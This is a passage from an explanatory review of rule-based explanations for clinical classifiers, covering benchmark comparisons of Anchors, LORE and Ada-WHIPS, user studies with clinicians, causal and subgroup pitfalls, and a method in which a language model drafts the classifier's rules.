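2. It divides each tree's weight among the conditions on the path, according to how far each condition shifts the mix of classes. On P1's path in the example tree, "creatinine at least 1.5" raises the share of "high" from 50% to 86%, and "emergency" raises it to 100%. Measured as relative entropy, the shifts are 0.41 and 0.22 bits, so creatinine gets 65% of the weight and emergency 35%.
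3. It adds up the weights of identical conditions across trees and keeps the heaviest, for example the top 20%.
4. It starts the rule with the heaviest condition, works down the list, and keeps a further condition only if the stability score rises. Finally, it drops any condition whose reversal would barely lower precision.

The test data ranged from 303 heart patients to 25,000 hospital records. Hatwell and colleagues explained up to 1,000 test cases per dataset and scored each rule on the other test cases. The table gives average coverage and precision for one of the two versions of AdaBoost they used.

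| Dataset | Coverage: Ada-WHIPS | Coverage: Anchors | Coverage: LORE | Precision: Ada-WHIPS | Precision: Anchors | Precision: LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 36% | 15% | 39% | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Foetal heart traces | 39% | 6% | 44% | 94% | 99% | 82% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 32% | 6% | 11% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Heart disease | 23% | 11% | 33% | 87% | 96% | 63% |
| Mental health survey 2016 | 50% | 39% | 38% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
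| Mental health survey 2014 | 34% | 15% | – | 93% | 98% | – |
| Hospital readmission | 18% | 1% | – | 90% | 82% | – |
| Thyroid disease | 36% | 6% | – | 92% | 94% | – |
| Household survey | 67% | 27% | – | 96% | 97% | – |

Ada-WHIPS covered more cases than Anchors on every dataset, usually with slightly lower precision. Hatwell and colleagues show rule length only in a chart, where some Anchors rules are very long. Some of these rules were so specific that they covered no other test case, and the researchers scored their precision as zero. This happened to 15% of the Anchors rules on the readmission data and to as many as 28% of the LORE rules on the retinopathy data. Without the zeros, the average precision for Anchors on the readmission data would be about 96% instead of 82%.

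The type of classifier also affected coverage more than the table shows. With the other version of AdaBoost, Anchors' coverage on the readmission data rose from 1% to 13%, while Ada-WHIPS's coverage hardly changed. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a published coverage figure will hold for its own model, even if the data are similar.

### When a lead is more than chance

One unusual dataset can skew an average over several datasets, so researchers often compare ranks instead. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset, averages each method's ranks, and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. On the five datasets with coverage results for all three methods, Ada-WHIPS and LORE both have an average coverage rank of 1.6 and Anchors has 2.8, where 1 is best.

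A further test then compares pairs of methods. Two average ranks differ significantly if the gap exceeds the critical difference,

CD = z × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and z depends on the significance level. With three methods, five datasets and z = 2.39, which corrects for three comparisons at the 5% level, CD is 1.51. Anchors is 1.2 behind, which isn't enough. A critical-difference diagram shows this by placing the methods on a line according to their average rank and joining those that are too close to separate. In this case, one bar would join all three.

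Hatwell and colleagues report much stronger results because they count each test case within a dataset as an observation. With the 637 foetal heart traces, a gap of 0.13 is significant. Such a test shows that a difference is real for one classifier and one dataset, but a hospital needs to know whether it would recur elsewhere. Treating each dataset as a single observation is a better way to find out. Ada-WHIPS had higher coverage than Anchors on all nine datasets, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Anchors had higher average precision on seven of the nine with one version of AdaBoost and on four with the other, so neither method is clearly ahead on precision.

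Average precision and average rank can favour different methods on the same data. On the readmission data in the table, Ada-WHIPS has the higher average precision, but Anchors has the better average rank across patients (1.24 against 1.76). Anchors was usually slightly more precise, and when it occasionally produced a useless rule, it dropped only one place in the ranking for that patient. A small chance of a useless rule may matter more to a clinician than slightly better precision in a typical rule.

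### The right class from the wrong variables

A rule set can match the classifier's output while relying on different variables than the classifier does. To check this, Kozielski and colleagues counted the variables in a rule and took the same number from the top of the classifier's importance ranking. They then divided the number of variables on both lists by the total number of distinct variables across the two lists. For P1, the rule "age at least 65, emergency and diabetes, so high" shares admission and diabetes with the classifier's top three variables, which are creatinine, admission and diabetes. The two lists contain four distinct variables, so the score is 0.5.

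They also built a learner that uses the ranking. It starts with the most important variable and adds others in order. The table shows average scores over the 30 datasets.

| Classifier | Ordinary rules | Rules guided by one overall ranking | Rules guided by a ranking for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.71 | too slow to compute |
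| XGBoost | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The ordinary rules matched the classifiers' decisions with a kappa above 0.8, but their median score was zero for random forests and support vector machines. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a rule names the right variables.

The improvement from the ranking is partly built in, because the guided learner receives the same ranking that is later used to score its rules. The ordinary rules were scored against one overall ranking, although the reasons for a single prediction may differ from it. If a rule uses neutrophils where the classifier uses leucocytes, the score counts this as a mismatch even though the two rise and fall together. Guidance also reduced agreement with the classifier's decisions, slightly with a ranking for each case and clearly with the overall ranking.

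Anchors did better than the ordinary rules but worse than the guided ones. On the 21 datasets where it finished, it scored 0.34 to 0.52, while the guided learner scored 0.72 to 0.78. The differences were statistically significant for random forests and XGBoost in critical-difference diagrams, this time with datasets as the unit, and for support vector machines in a separate test.

In one childhood leukaemia case, XGBoost correctly predicted "no genetic aberrations" from 17 cell markers. The guided learner explained this prediction with four markers, Anchors with five and a standard rule learner with two. All three rules had a precision of 100%, but the standard learner's two markers appeared in neither of the other rules. A haematologist who saw only one rule would not know that an equally precise rule used entirely different markers.

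### Short and long rule sets on clinical data

Longer rule sets do not necessarily predict better. *Comparative Study of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers for Medical Applications* (Czmil, 2023) compared 16 fuzzy and classical rule learners on 12 clinical datasets with 80 to 830 patients each. The study used default settings and ten-fold cross-validation, which tests rules on each tenth of the data after learning them from the rest. The learners predicted real outcomes, so the results measure accuracy, not fidelity. The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

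| Learner | MCC | AUC | Rules | Variable mentions in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPR (fuzzy labels "low" and "high") | 0.459 | 0.720 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| OIGA (genetic search) | 0.457 | 0.714 | 30.0 | 399 |
| RIPPER | 0.452 | 0.730 | 16.2 | 51 |
| Rules from C4.5 trees | 0.446 | 0.724 | 8.4 | 19 |
| C4.5 tree | 0.438 | 0.710 | 11.5 | 57 |
| Trees with sloping cuts | 0.402 | 0.703 | 61.2 | 1,059 |
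| 1R (one variable only) | 0.228 | 0.610 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The ten best learners were within 0.021 of each other on MCC, and GPR did not differ significantly from nine of its 15 rivals in a signed-rank test. Rule size varied far more. OIGA achieved the same result as GPR, but its rules mentioned variables about 60 times as often. These figures hardly support Czmil's conclusion that accurate algorithms tend to produce long and complex rules. Only 1R, which is restricted to one variable, was clearly too simple.

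Accuracy and average sensitivity are the same quantity by the paper's formulas, but their reported values differ by up to ten percentage points, so MCC and AUC are safer guides. Czmil also compares the rules' length in characters, which partly measures formatting. OIGA prints 16 decimal places, and one of its conditions gives sex a lower limit of 1.67 and an upper limit of 1.20, which no patient can meet as written. GPR's rules are short partly because conditions such as "step count is high" omit the number a clinician would need to check them.

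On one dataset, about type 1 diabetes in schoolchildren, seven of the 16 learners started with a limit of 60,837 steps but then added quite different conditions. So the first condition of a rule may be fairly robust even when the rest depends on the algorithm. Finding out which of these algorithms makes the best surrogate would require repeating the study with a classifier's output instead of the outcomes.

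### Closeness to a clinical protocol

A new model can be more accurate overall than doctors' existing protocol yet fail on patients whom the protocol handles correctly. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) therefore measure relative accuracy, the share of the protocol's correct predictions that the model also gets right. If a hospital's protocol were "age at least 70 and diabetes, so high", it would be right for P1, P3, P5 and P11. The invented classifier misses P11, so its relative accuracy would be 3/4.

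The test used records of 768 women and a protocol of two rules for diabetes. The protocol classifies a woman as diabetic if her body mass index is at least 30 and her glucose is at least 126, and as healthy if her index is at most 25 and her glucose is at most 100. One neural network learned from the data alone. Another gave 2.5 times the weight to training cases that the protocol classified correctly.

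| Measure | Data only | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Share of diabetes cases found | 59.9% | 68.9% |
| Share of positive predictions that were right | 68.4% | 65.7% |
| Relative accuracy | 90.3% | 96.5% |

The two networks have similar accuracy, but the second has higher relative accuracy. This is expected, because its training rewarded almost exactly what relative accuracy measures. The useful finding is that the extra weight in training did not reduce overall accuracy. Relative accuracy excludes the protocol's mistakes and every patient the protocol does not cover, such as a woman with a body mass index of 27, so a model that merely copied the protocol would score 100%.

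Sirocchi and colleagues then extracted between 2 and 12 rules from each network and compared them with the protocol. They split each variable at every threshold used in any of the rule sets, marked the intervals each rule allows, and calculated the fraction of intervals on which two rules agree. "Creatinine at least 1.5" and "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" agree on three of four intervals, so their similarity is 0.75. If another rule in the sets includes diabetes, the two rules also agree on both diabetes intervals and their similarity rises to 0.83, although neither rule has changed. Scores from studies with different variables are therefore not comparable.

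The rules from the second network were closer to the protocol at every rule-set size. They also varied less across 100 retrained networks once a set had more than five rules. But closeness to a protocol is a useful criterion for classifiers, not for explanations. If a network ignores the protocol, faithful rules should differ from it, and rules that resembled it would mislead the doctor.

### Where the studies agree

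How Anchors ranks on coverage depends on the methods it is compared with. It came last on nearly every dataset in Hatwell and colleagues' study, first in Kozielski and colleagues' study, and joint first in Bobek and Nalepa's test of LUX. Kozielski and colleagues calculate coverage by dividing by the number of cases in the class instead of all cases, so "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes" would have a coverage of 4/6 instead of 4/12. This changes the figures but not the ranking within a study. The rankings more likely differ because Ada-WHIPS penalises narrow rules, while the guided learner builds a rule around each case and selects conditions for precision alone.

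The choice of measure can also determine which method does better. GreedyRuleCF beat Anchors in a test that allowed no exceptions to a rule, but Anchors is not designed to guarantee rules without exceptions. LORE was less precise than Anchors on all five of Hatwell and colleagues' shared datasets, but in Guidotti and colleagues' experiments its rules varied less between runs than those of Anchors.

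Studies also repeatedly find that Anchors loses coverage when it must be more precise, and that both Anchors and LORE are slow on large datasets. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't show which method is best, because researchers mostly tested their own method against one or two older ones.

Simple baselines performed well in the studies that included them. An ordinary decision tree was among the best methods on CREP, and C4.5 was within 0.021 of the highest MCC on clinical data. A hospital comparing methods on its own classifier should therefore include a small tree trained on the classifier's output. If a newer method does not outperform that tree on new patients, its extra running time is hard to justify.

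## Testing the explanations with clinicians

A small tree that matches the classifier on every new patient may still not help a physician who is discharging one. Developers have to test it with people to find out, and many don't. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 62 papers on explainable AI, in which 97% stressed that explanations serve a user's need but 41% had not tested theirs with any users. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies, only 11% of which asked healthcare professionals for feedback on the explanations.

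### Understanding, persuasion and better decisions

A useful test measures whether clinicians can predict the classifier's output for a new patient, notice when the output is wrong, make better decisions with the explanation than without it, and work at least as quickly. Whether they like or trust the explanation is a separate question, and their answers may not match what they do.

In a prediction test, a physician might see the rule "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" and then a new elective patient without diabetes whose creatinine is 2.0. A physician who answers "high" has applied the rule correctly but is wrong about the classifier, which returns "low". A physician who had also seen P8 would be more likely to answer correctly. The students in the 2018 Anchors experiment took this kind of test, but most later studies with clinicians only collected ratings.

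A test should count separately how often physicians follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because their overall accuracy can rise even when they catch fewer errors. The invented classifier is right about ten of the twelve patients and wrong about P6 and P11. Suppose that physicians without an explanation accept eight of the ten correct outputs and one of the two wrong ones, so they are right about nine patients. If an explanation persuades them to accept every output, they are right about ten patients but miss both errors. The hospital could have had the same result by letting the classifier decide alone.

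Most experiments compare giving an explanation with giving none. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) instead compares an explanation with the model itself, to test whether the explanation makes the model easier or harder to understand than simply showing it. This comparison is fairer for a classifier that is already a short list of rules.

### Rules that persuade even when the advice is wrong

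Van der Waa and colleagues tested rules on most of these points, but with lay people. Healthy adults in the Netherlands imagined having type 1 diabetes and choosing an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious system advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a pair of rules. For example, the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A third group saw the advice with two past situations instead of rules, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had proved correct.

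In the first experiment, 45 people went through 18 situations with the system's advice, then tried to predict its advice in 30 new situations and name the factor that decided it. Rules had a small positive effect on understanding. According to notes on *Evaluating XAI*, rules helped people name the decisive factor, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict the system's advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that both rules and examples give details about a single decision and leave out the reasoning behind it, a limit that all local rules share.

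The second experiment had 45 new participants and a system that made mistakes. The advice was wrong in six of the 18 practice situations, and people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In the 30 test situations, both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Neither led to more correct decisions than the advice alone. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected rules to have little persuasive power, because a rule only states facts about the system.

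The system's mistakes came from badly placed limits. For instance, it reacted to temperatures above 31 degrees when the correct limit was 26. The rule "above 31 degrees" accurately described the faulty system, and only someone who knew the correct limit could see the fault. The participants didn't know it, because the study excluded people with diabetes or extensive knowledge of the disease. An endocrinologist might have spotted the wrong limit at once, so the experiment may understate how much rules can help experts. But the participants also had the advantage of immediate feedback on every practice decision, which clinicians lack. And because the researchers wrote the rules by hand, no participant had to deal with a rule that misdescribed the system.

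Most of the evidence on how clinicians handle wrong predictions concerns other kinds of explanation. Haas and colleagues summarise an experiment in which radiologists saw heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. The radiologists diagnosed more accurately with heatmaps than with the prediction alone, but they overruled the model's wrong outputs less often. This is the same pattern as with the twelve patients, where total accuracy rises while error detection falls.

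At least one experiment with clinicians included rules. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, describe a study by Jacobs and others that compared rules with attribution explanations, which give each variable a weight. The study's explanations did not come from an actual model. Brown and colleagues cite it and another study to warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong. A hospital should not assume that a short, readable rule will protect its staff from a bad output. The rule could make physicians more likely to accept the output by giving them a ready-made reason to agree.

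### Four physicians who wanted the rules removed

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) is about a system that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. In an earlier questionnaire, future users saw simple sketches of 17 kinds of explanation and selected five, including rules. The team then built a more realistic mock-up and discussed it with four resident physicians and, separately, four nurses.

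The physicians understood the rules and correctly described what the display showed. They preferred an if-then sentence to a decision tree. Three of the four agreed that the rules were easy to understand and nicely presented, and the fourth gave no answer. But all four rated the rules unsuitable for everyday clinical work and asked the team to leave them out. They feared that users would form too simple a picture of the model, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn rules that were wrong or not clinically validated. A note explaining that the rules were approximations would take up more space on the screen. One physician wrote "False security." Because of these objections, the team did not show the rules to the nurses.

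The four physicians' opinions were not independent, because they gave them in one discussion and had all helped to develop the system. They also judged a mock-up with artificial data, with no real patient or prediction to explain. But their second fear is hard to dismiss, because "Creatinine at least 1.5, so high" looks exactly like a line from a guideline, and a junior doctor who reads it twenty times may remember it as one. Showing outcomes and exceptions with the rule might reduce this risk, but we can't tell from this study because the physicians saw only two formats, a sentence and a tree.

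Participants chose rules when the questionnaire showed them a sketch, but rejected them after discussing a fuller mock-up and picturing the display on their own ward. They changed their minds long before anyone had used the system, so a survey of preferences is a weak basis for deciding what to build.

### What cardiologists and ward staff preferred

Haas and colleagues interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each saw the same patient, for whom a model using seven laboratory values had predicted a high risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The interviewees compared a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and a two-condition rule from Anchors. The accompanying table shows how many interviewees made at least one positive comment on each point.

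| | SHAP chart | Counterfactuals | Anchors rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Completeness | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Information about accuracy | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Trust | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Ranked first | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Ten of the fifteen clinicians ranked the rule last. The most common complaint, also from ten people, was that it told them nothing new. "I don't need the AI to restate it," said the internist. Others objected that the rule's conclusion, a risk of 67% to 100%, was too broad to show which patient to call first. Four found part of the rule unclear, such as where its limits came from.

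Yet as many people found the rule useful as the other two, and only two people commented negatively on its usefulness. Some liked having limits they could remember, and one suggested that the rule would suit a discharge letter or a general practitioner. A rule that a cardiologist finds uninteresting may still help someone outside the specialty, but the ventilation physicians were worried about those same readers.

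The interviewees may have preferred the chart because it covered more of the patient's values than the rule did, or because it was a picture and the rule was text, so the ranking does not show that rules are a worse kind of explanation than charts. A rule with four conditions, printed next to the patient's values, might have ranked higher. The interviewees also saw only one example of each explanation and did not have to predict an output or find a mistake.

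Brown and colleagues used a more realistic set-up. Their model, trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. At two American academic medical centres, 39 nurses and physicians worked through five synthetic cases and saw an attribution explanation, a counterfactual and an Anchors rule for each. They rated their agreement with statements about the explanations from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five variables they thought most indicated high risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

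| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrased.) Attribution came first on every line, and the differences were statistically significant. On the three rating questions, however, they were only about a fifth of a point on a scale that spans four points. When the participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. For understanding, rules scored 0.82 and attribution scored 0.85.

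These results are mostly reports of what participants felt. Only the ranking measured behaviour, and it shows that explanations changed participants' minds but not whether their judgements improved. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and a clinician on the team had confirmed that they looked high risk. More trust was therefore reasonable in every case, so the study could not have detected trust in a wrong prediction.

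The wording of the rules may also have made them less effective. One rule required lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, at 25.8 hours, a delivered oxygen concentration above 21, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so the oxygen condition means the patient was receiving extra oxygen. A nurse would understand "on extra oxygen" faster than a number.

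Brown and colleagues describe their 39 participants as one of the largest groups of clinicians in a study of explanations, but a trial of over-reliance would need more. Suppose clinicians overrule half of the wrong outputs without an explanation and a third with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, a trial needs about 136 independent judgments of wrong outputs in each group. If each clinician judges four wrong outputs, each group needs at least 34 clinicians, and more in practice because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

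### Whether shorter rules are clearer

Most rule learners favour short rules, on the assumption that people understand them better. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested this assumption in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* with 390 people recruited online, who gave nearly 3,000 judgments. In most tasks, participants saw a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases, and judged which was more plausible. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, and films. Participants found the longer rules more plausible in two of these domains, and length made no difference in the other two.

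In the mushroom data, a long rule can be as general as a short one. The rule "foul odour, so poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. Another rule, which lists a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk, covers 2,192, also all poisonous. The short rule is the quickest way to tell the classes apart, but the long one may sound more like an explanation because it describes what many poisonous mushrooms have in common.

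In a later talk, *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz summarises the result as no evidence that shorter rules are better understood. This goes further than the experiment, which measured plausibility, not comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues define a model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their participants did not apply any rules and were told they need not check whether the rules were correct.

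A rule that clinicians find convincing can still lead them to predict the classifier's output wrongly. Adding "age at least 65" to the creatinine rule does not change which of the twelve patients it covers. Many clinicians would probably find the longer rule more convincing, since older patients do return to hospital more often. But given a 55-year-old emergency patient with a creatinine of 1.9, a reader of the longer rule would conclude that age mattered and guess "low", while the classifier returns "high".

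Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. After reading about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, 85% of people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Being both cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An extra condition in a rule can raise precision, as "emergency" does for the creatinine rule, so preferring longer rules is not always a fallacy. It is an error when the added condition only makes the patient sound more typical, as age does here.

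Familiarity has a similar effect. People rated the rule that a host city of the Summer Olympics has a high quality of life above one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, which they rated low, although both rules separated the cities well. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite work in which experts accepted rules more readily when the conditions pointed in the expected direction. This is a hazard for a hospital checking a classifier, because a rule that sounds wrong may expose a defect, such as a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma.

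Clinicians in two studies might both be content with rules of three or four conditions. Of the 38 who answered Brown and colleagues' question about rule length, 32 wanted a short list of the most important conditions instead of the full list, but the full rules in that study had only two to six conditions, with an average of 3.8. Most of Haas and colleagues' interviewees found two conditions too few. Earlier work cited by van der Waa and colleagues also suggests a moderate number, since people relied too much on the system when an explanation listed too many factors and too much on themselves when it listed too few. None of these studies measured how well clinicians predict a classifier's output from rules of different lengths, which is the result needed to settle the question.

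### What to put on the screen

The best-supported choice is to show a little at first and more on request. Jung and colleagues put the system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values next to the recommendation, and everything else one click away. Both physicians and nurses liked the first level. The physicians were also satisfied with the second, apart from the rules, but the nurses doubted they would open it. Eight of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed wanted to combine several types of explanation, as did 18 of the 39 in Brown and colleagues' study. A bar chart with a rule one click away would fit these preferences better than a rule alone.

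The first view needs only one rule, or two if the patient has two separate reasons. Even if Luo's diabetes software had shown only the matching rules that came with a suggested intervention, each patient would still have had an average of 29.8 rules. Several conditions can be easier to check in a table than in a sentence. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, notes that tables and matrices line up the parts of different rules for comparison. A column with the patient's own values would let a nurse confirm each condition without opening the chart.

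The case for printing coverage and precision as counts is more indirect. Eight of Haas and colleagues' interviewees complained that the rule gave them too little information about the prediction's accuracy, and only four were satisfied. For a new patient like P5, one line could supply this information: "Creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes: 4 of 4 past patients rated high, 3 of 4 readmitted." The second figure shows that the classifier can be wrong, and the line is shorter than the disclaimer that the ventilation physicians did not want. Whether clinicians read such counts correctly remains to be tested.

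Showing exceptions beside the rule has even less direct support. The examples in van der Waa and colleagues' study did not protect people from wrong advice, but both showed situations in which the advice had been correct. Neither was a counter-example like P8 or a failure like P6, the patient whom the classifier rated "high" but who stayed out of hospital. For a patient like P5, P6 seems the more promising case to show. It belongs on the first level, because staff who never open the second level would miss a warning placed there.

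Cases from other patients need clear labels, because six of Haas and colleagues' fifteen interviewees initially read the three counterfactuals as one patient's values over time. A physician who misread P6 in the same way would think the current patient's creatinine had been 1.6 last week. The label "Another patient, rated high, not readmitted" prevents this but adds reading time. Seven of the interviewees already found the table of counterfactuals slow to read, so a hospital should time its staff with and without the extra case before making it a fixed part of the display.

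## Deciding whether the rules are fit for a clinical decision

Suppose the rule "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes, so high" matches the classifier on every new patient at a hospital, and staff understand it. The rule can still repeat the classifier's mistakes, as it does for P6, who met both conditions but wasn't readmitted. It also doesn't show that high creatinine causes readmission, or that lowering it would prevent readmission. And the rule may stop matching the classifier when the software moves to another hospital or the vendor retrains the classifier.

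### Why the asthma rule was true and dangerous

In a 1990s pneumonia project, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a rule learner produced the rule "asthma, so lower risk". The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals typically gave these patients intensive care at once. The team set aside a more accurate neural network because nobody could tell whether it had learned similar patterns.

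A model trained on past records predicts risk under the treatment patients received, but a doctor needs to know the risk under the treatment they are about to choose. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die on an ordinary ward but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 10% of other patients die. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others, and a model that learns this predicts correctly. If a hospital then uses the low prediction to keep asthma patients on the ward, their death rate rises to 20%.

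The same gap affects P5. High creatinine may reflect dehydration, which fluids can correct, or chronic kidney disease, which they can't. The rule is the same in both cases. A hospital can use a prediction without knowing causes, for example to decide which patients to call after discharge. But it needs evidence, ideally from a trial, that the calls keep flagged patients out of hospital.

### Another hospital or a new version

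A rule's precision depends on the mix of patients. "Creatinine at least 1.5, so high" is wrong about elective patients without diabetes, who account for one of the seven patients it covers in the example. In a surgical hospital where they made up half of the covered patients, the rule's precision would fall from 86% to 50% with the same classifier. The sufficient rule "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" would keep its precision of 100%, but its outcome precision could still change, because follow-up care may differ between hospitals. If a hospital records transfers from other wards as emergencies, the "emergency" condition will also cover different patients there.

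Classifiers can also learn patterns specific to a hospital directly. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite work by Zech and others (2018) on a model that was meant to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific marks. A classifier trained on a table of patient data could rely on a ward code in the same way.

A sufficient rule can stop being sufficient when the classifier is retrained. If a new version raised the creatinine threshold from 1.5 to 1.7, the prediction for P3 would change from "high" to "low", making P3 a counter-example to "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency". Every rule therefore needs the version number of the classifier it describes.

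### Precise overall, wrong for a group

Suppose a rule covers 1,000 patients, 950 in one group and 50 in another. It matches the classifier for 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one. That makes 931 + 20 = 951 matches, so the rule passes a 95% requirement even though it doesn't match the classifier for most of the smaller group.

To find such failures, the hospital has to calculate precision for each group and print the number of cases. The groups should include characteristics the rule doesn't mention, such as sex, age band, ethnicity and ward, and a few combinations of them. Checking small groups takes a lot of data. If a group makes up 5% of covered patients and the rule covers 10% of discharges, it takes about 11,800 discharges to collect the 59 cases needed for an upper bound of 5% on exceptions. With 20 groups, one or two may show low precision by chance, so the hospital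 should retest a suspicious result on new cases before changing the rule.

Checking only a rule's precision would not reveal an error that the rule shares with the classifier. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a small, elderly woman can have poor kidney function at a creatinine level that would be harmless in a muscular man. A classifier with one threshold for everybody could rate too many such women "low", and a rule that described the classifier perfectly would have no counter-examples among them. The hospital would find the problem only by comparing the share of "low" patients who returned in each group. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a warning by Adamson and Smith (2018) that algorithms trained mainly on Western populations can perform poorly in under-represented groups.

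### Explain the classifier or replace it

Rudin argues against explaining complex models. If an explanation always agrees with the classifier, the hospital can use the explanation alone. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about some patients, and the physician cannot tell which. The hospital also has to check two models instead of one. In the invented example, the two rules for "high" reproduce the classifier for every possible patient, so there is no reason to keep the original software.

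The argument is strongest if a readable model loses no accuracy, and Rudin holds that it often loses little or none on structured records with meaningful variables. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to detect depression from blood measurements and to predict outcomes in critical care, with 3,000 training patients for each task. Half of the test patients were positive, so guessing would score 50%.

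| Model | How it decides | Accuracy, depression | Accuracy, critical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Many decision trees | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| XGBoost | Many decision trees | 67.1% | 75.2% |
| APLR | Adds effects made of straight-line pieces | 65.2% | 75.8% |
| EBM | Adds one curve per variable and a few for pairs | 65.2% | 73.9% |
| CORELS | Ordered rule list | 59.8% | 71.3% |
| MHL | Program written by a language model | 56.1% | 70.5% |

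On the critical-care data, the best readable model was as accurate as the tree ensembles. On the depression data, it was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than they were, and the rule list was nine points less accurate. These results fit Rudin's claim better for models that add up curves than for short rules. The figures are averages of three runs with 1,000 test patients each, so a one-point difference means little. The earlier experiment with median cuts also found small losses in accuracy on medical data and large ones elsewhere, which suggests each hospital has to measure the loss on its own task.

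Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Doctors have long prescribed paracetamol because trials showed that it works, although its mechanism is only partly understood. By the same standard, the decision to use a classifier should depend on whether it improves patients' outcomes in a good trial, not on whether anyone can understand it.

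Defenders of explanations can reply with the asthma case. The model's predictions were accurate, so it would have passed a comparison with recorded outcomes. A trial might have exposed the danger, but only after some patients had lost the care that protected them. A doctor who read the rule could see the danger beforehand. The X-ray model supports the opposite side, since a test at another hospital can expose its fault even if nobody examines how it works.

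These arguments are compatible. Every model needs validation, and reading the rules can reveal faults that don't show up in past outcomes. Rudin's dilemma applies most directly when a clinician at the bedside sees a rule presented as the reason for one patient's output. It applies less when analysts use imperfect rules to look for defects, because they can test each suspicion by querying the classifier. But if a readable model is nearly as accurate as the classifier, the hospital should use the readable model instead.

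### Rules drafted by a language model

The last row of the table is Xu and colleagues' own method, Medical Heuristic Learning (MHL). A large language model writes a short program that serves as the classifier, so there is no separate model to explain. The program may branch like a decision tree or add up points. A points version of the invented classifier would give two points for creatinine of at least 1.5, one for an emergency and one for diabetes, and return "high" for a total of three or more.

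MHL builds the program in four steps:

1. Software summarises each variable in the training data and its association with the outcome.
2. The language model receives the variable names and the task, and suggests thresholds with a medical reason and a level of confidence.
3. From both tables, it writes a first program in the programming language Python.
4. In each later round, it sees a sample of the program's errors and of cases that the last edit broke, and makes a small change to thresholds, weights or conditions.

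The software keeps every version of the program that runs, even if it is worse than the one before, then chooses the version that did best on separate validation data. In one critical-care run, the first version identified about 95% of positive patients but correctly ruled out only about 15% of negative patients. Later edits reduced this imbalance, and the software chose the tenth version. Once in use, the program runs without the language model.

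MHL did best with very little data. With ten training patients, it classified 64.1% of critical-care test cases correctly, compared with 58.2% for the next best method. Xu and colleagues also report leading F1 scores on the depression data with 10 to 100 training patients. F1, which combines precision and the share of positive cases found, is misleading here. A program that called everybody depressed would have a precision of 0.5, find every case and score 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.667, which is higher than MHL's score at every training size (0.587 to 0.623).

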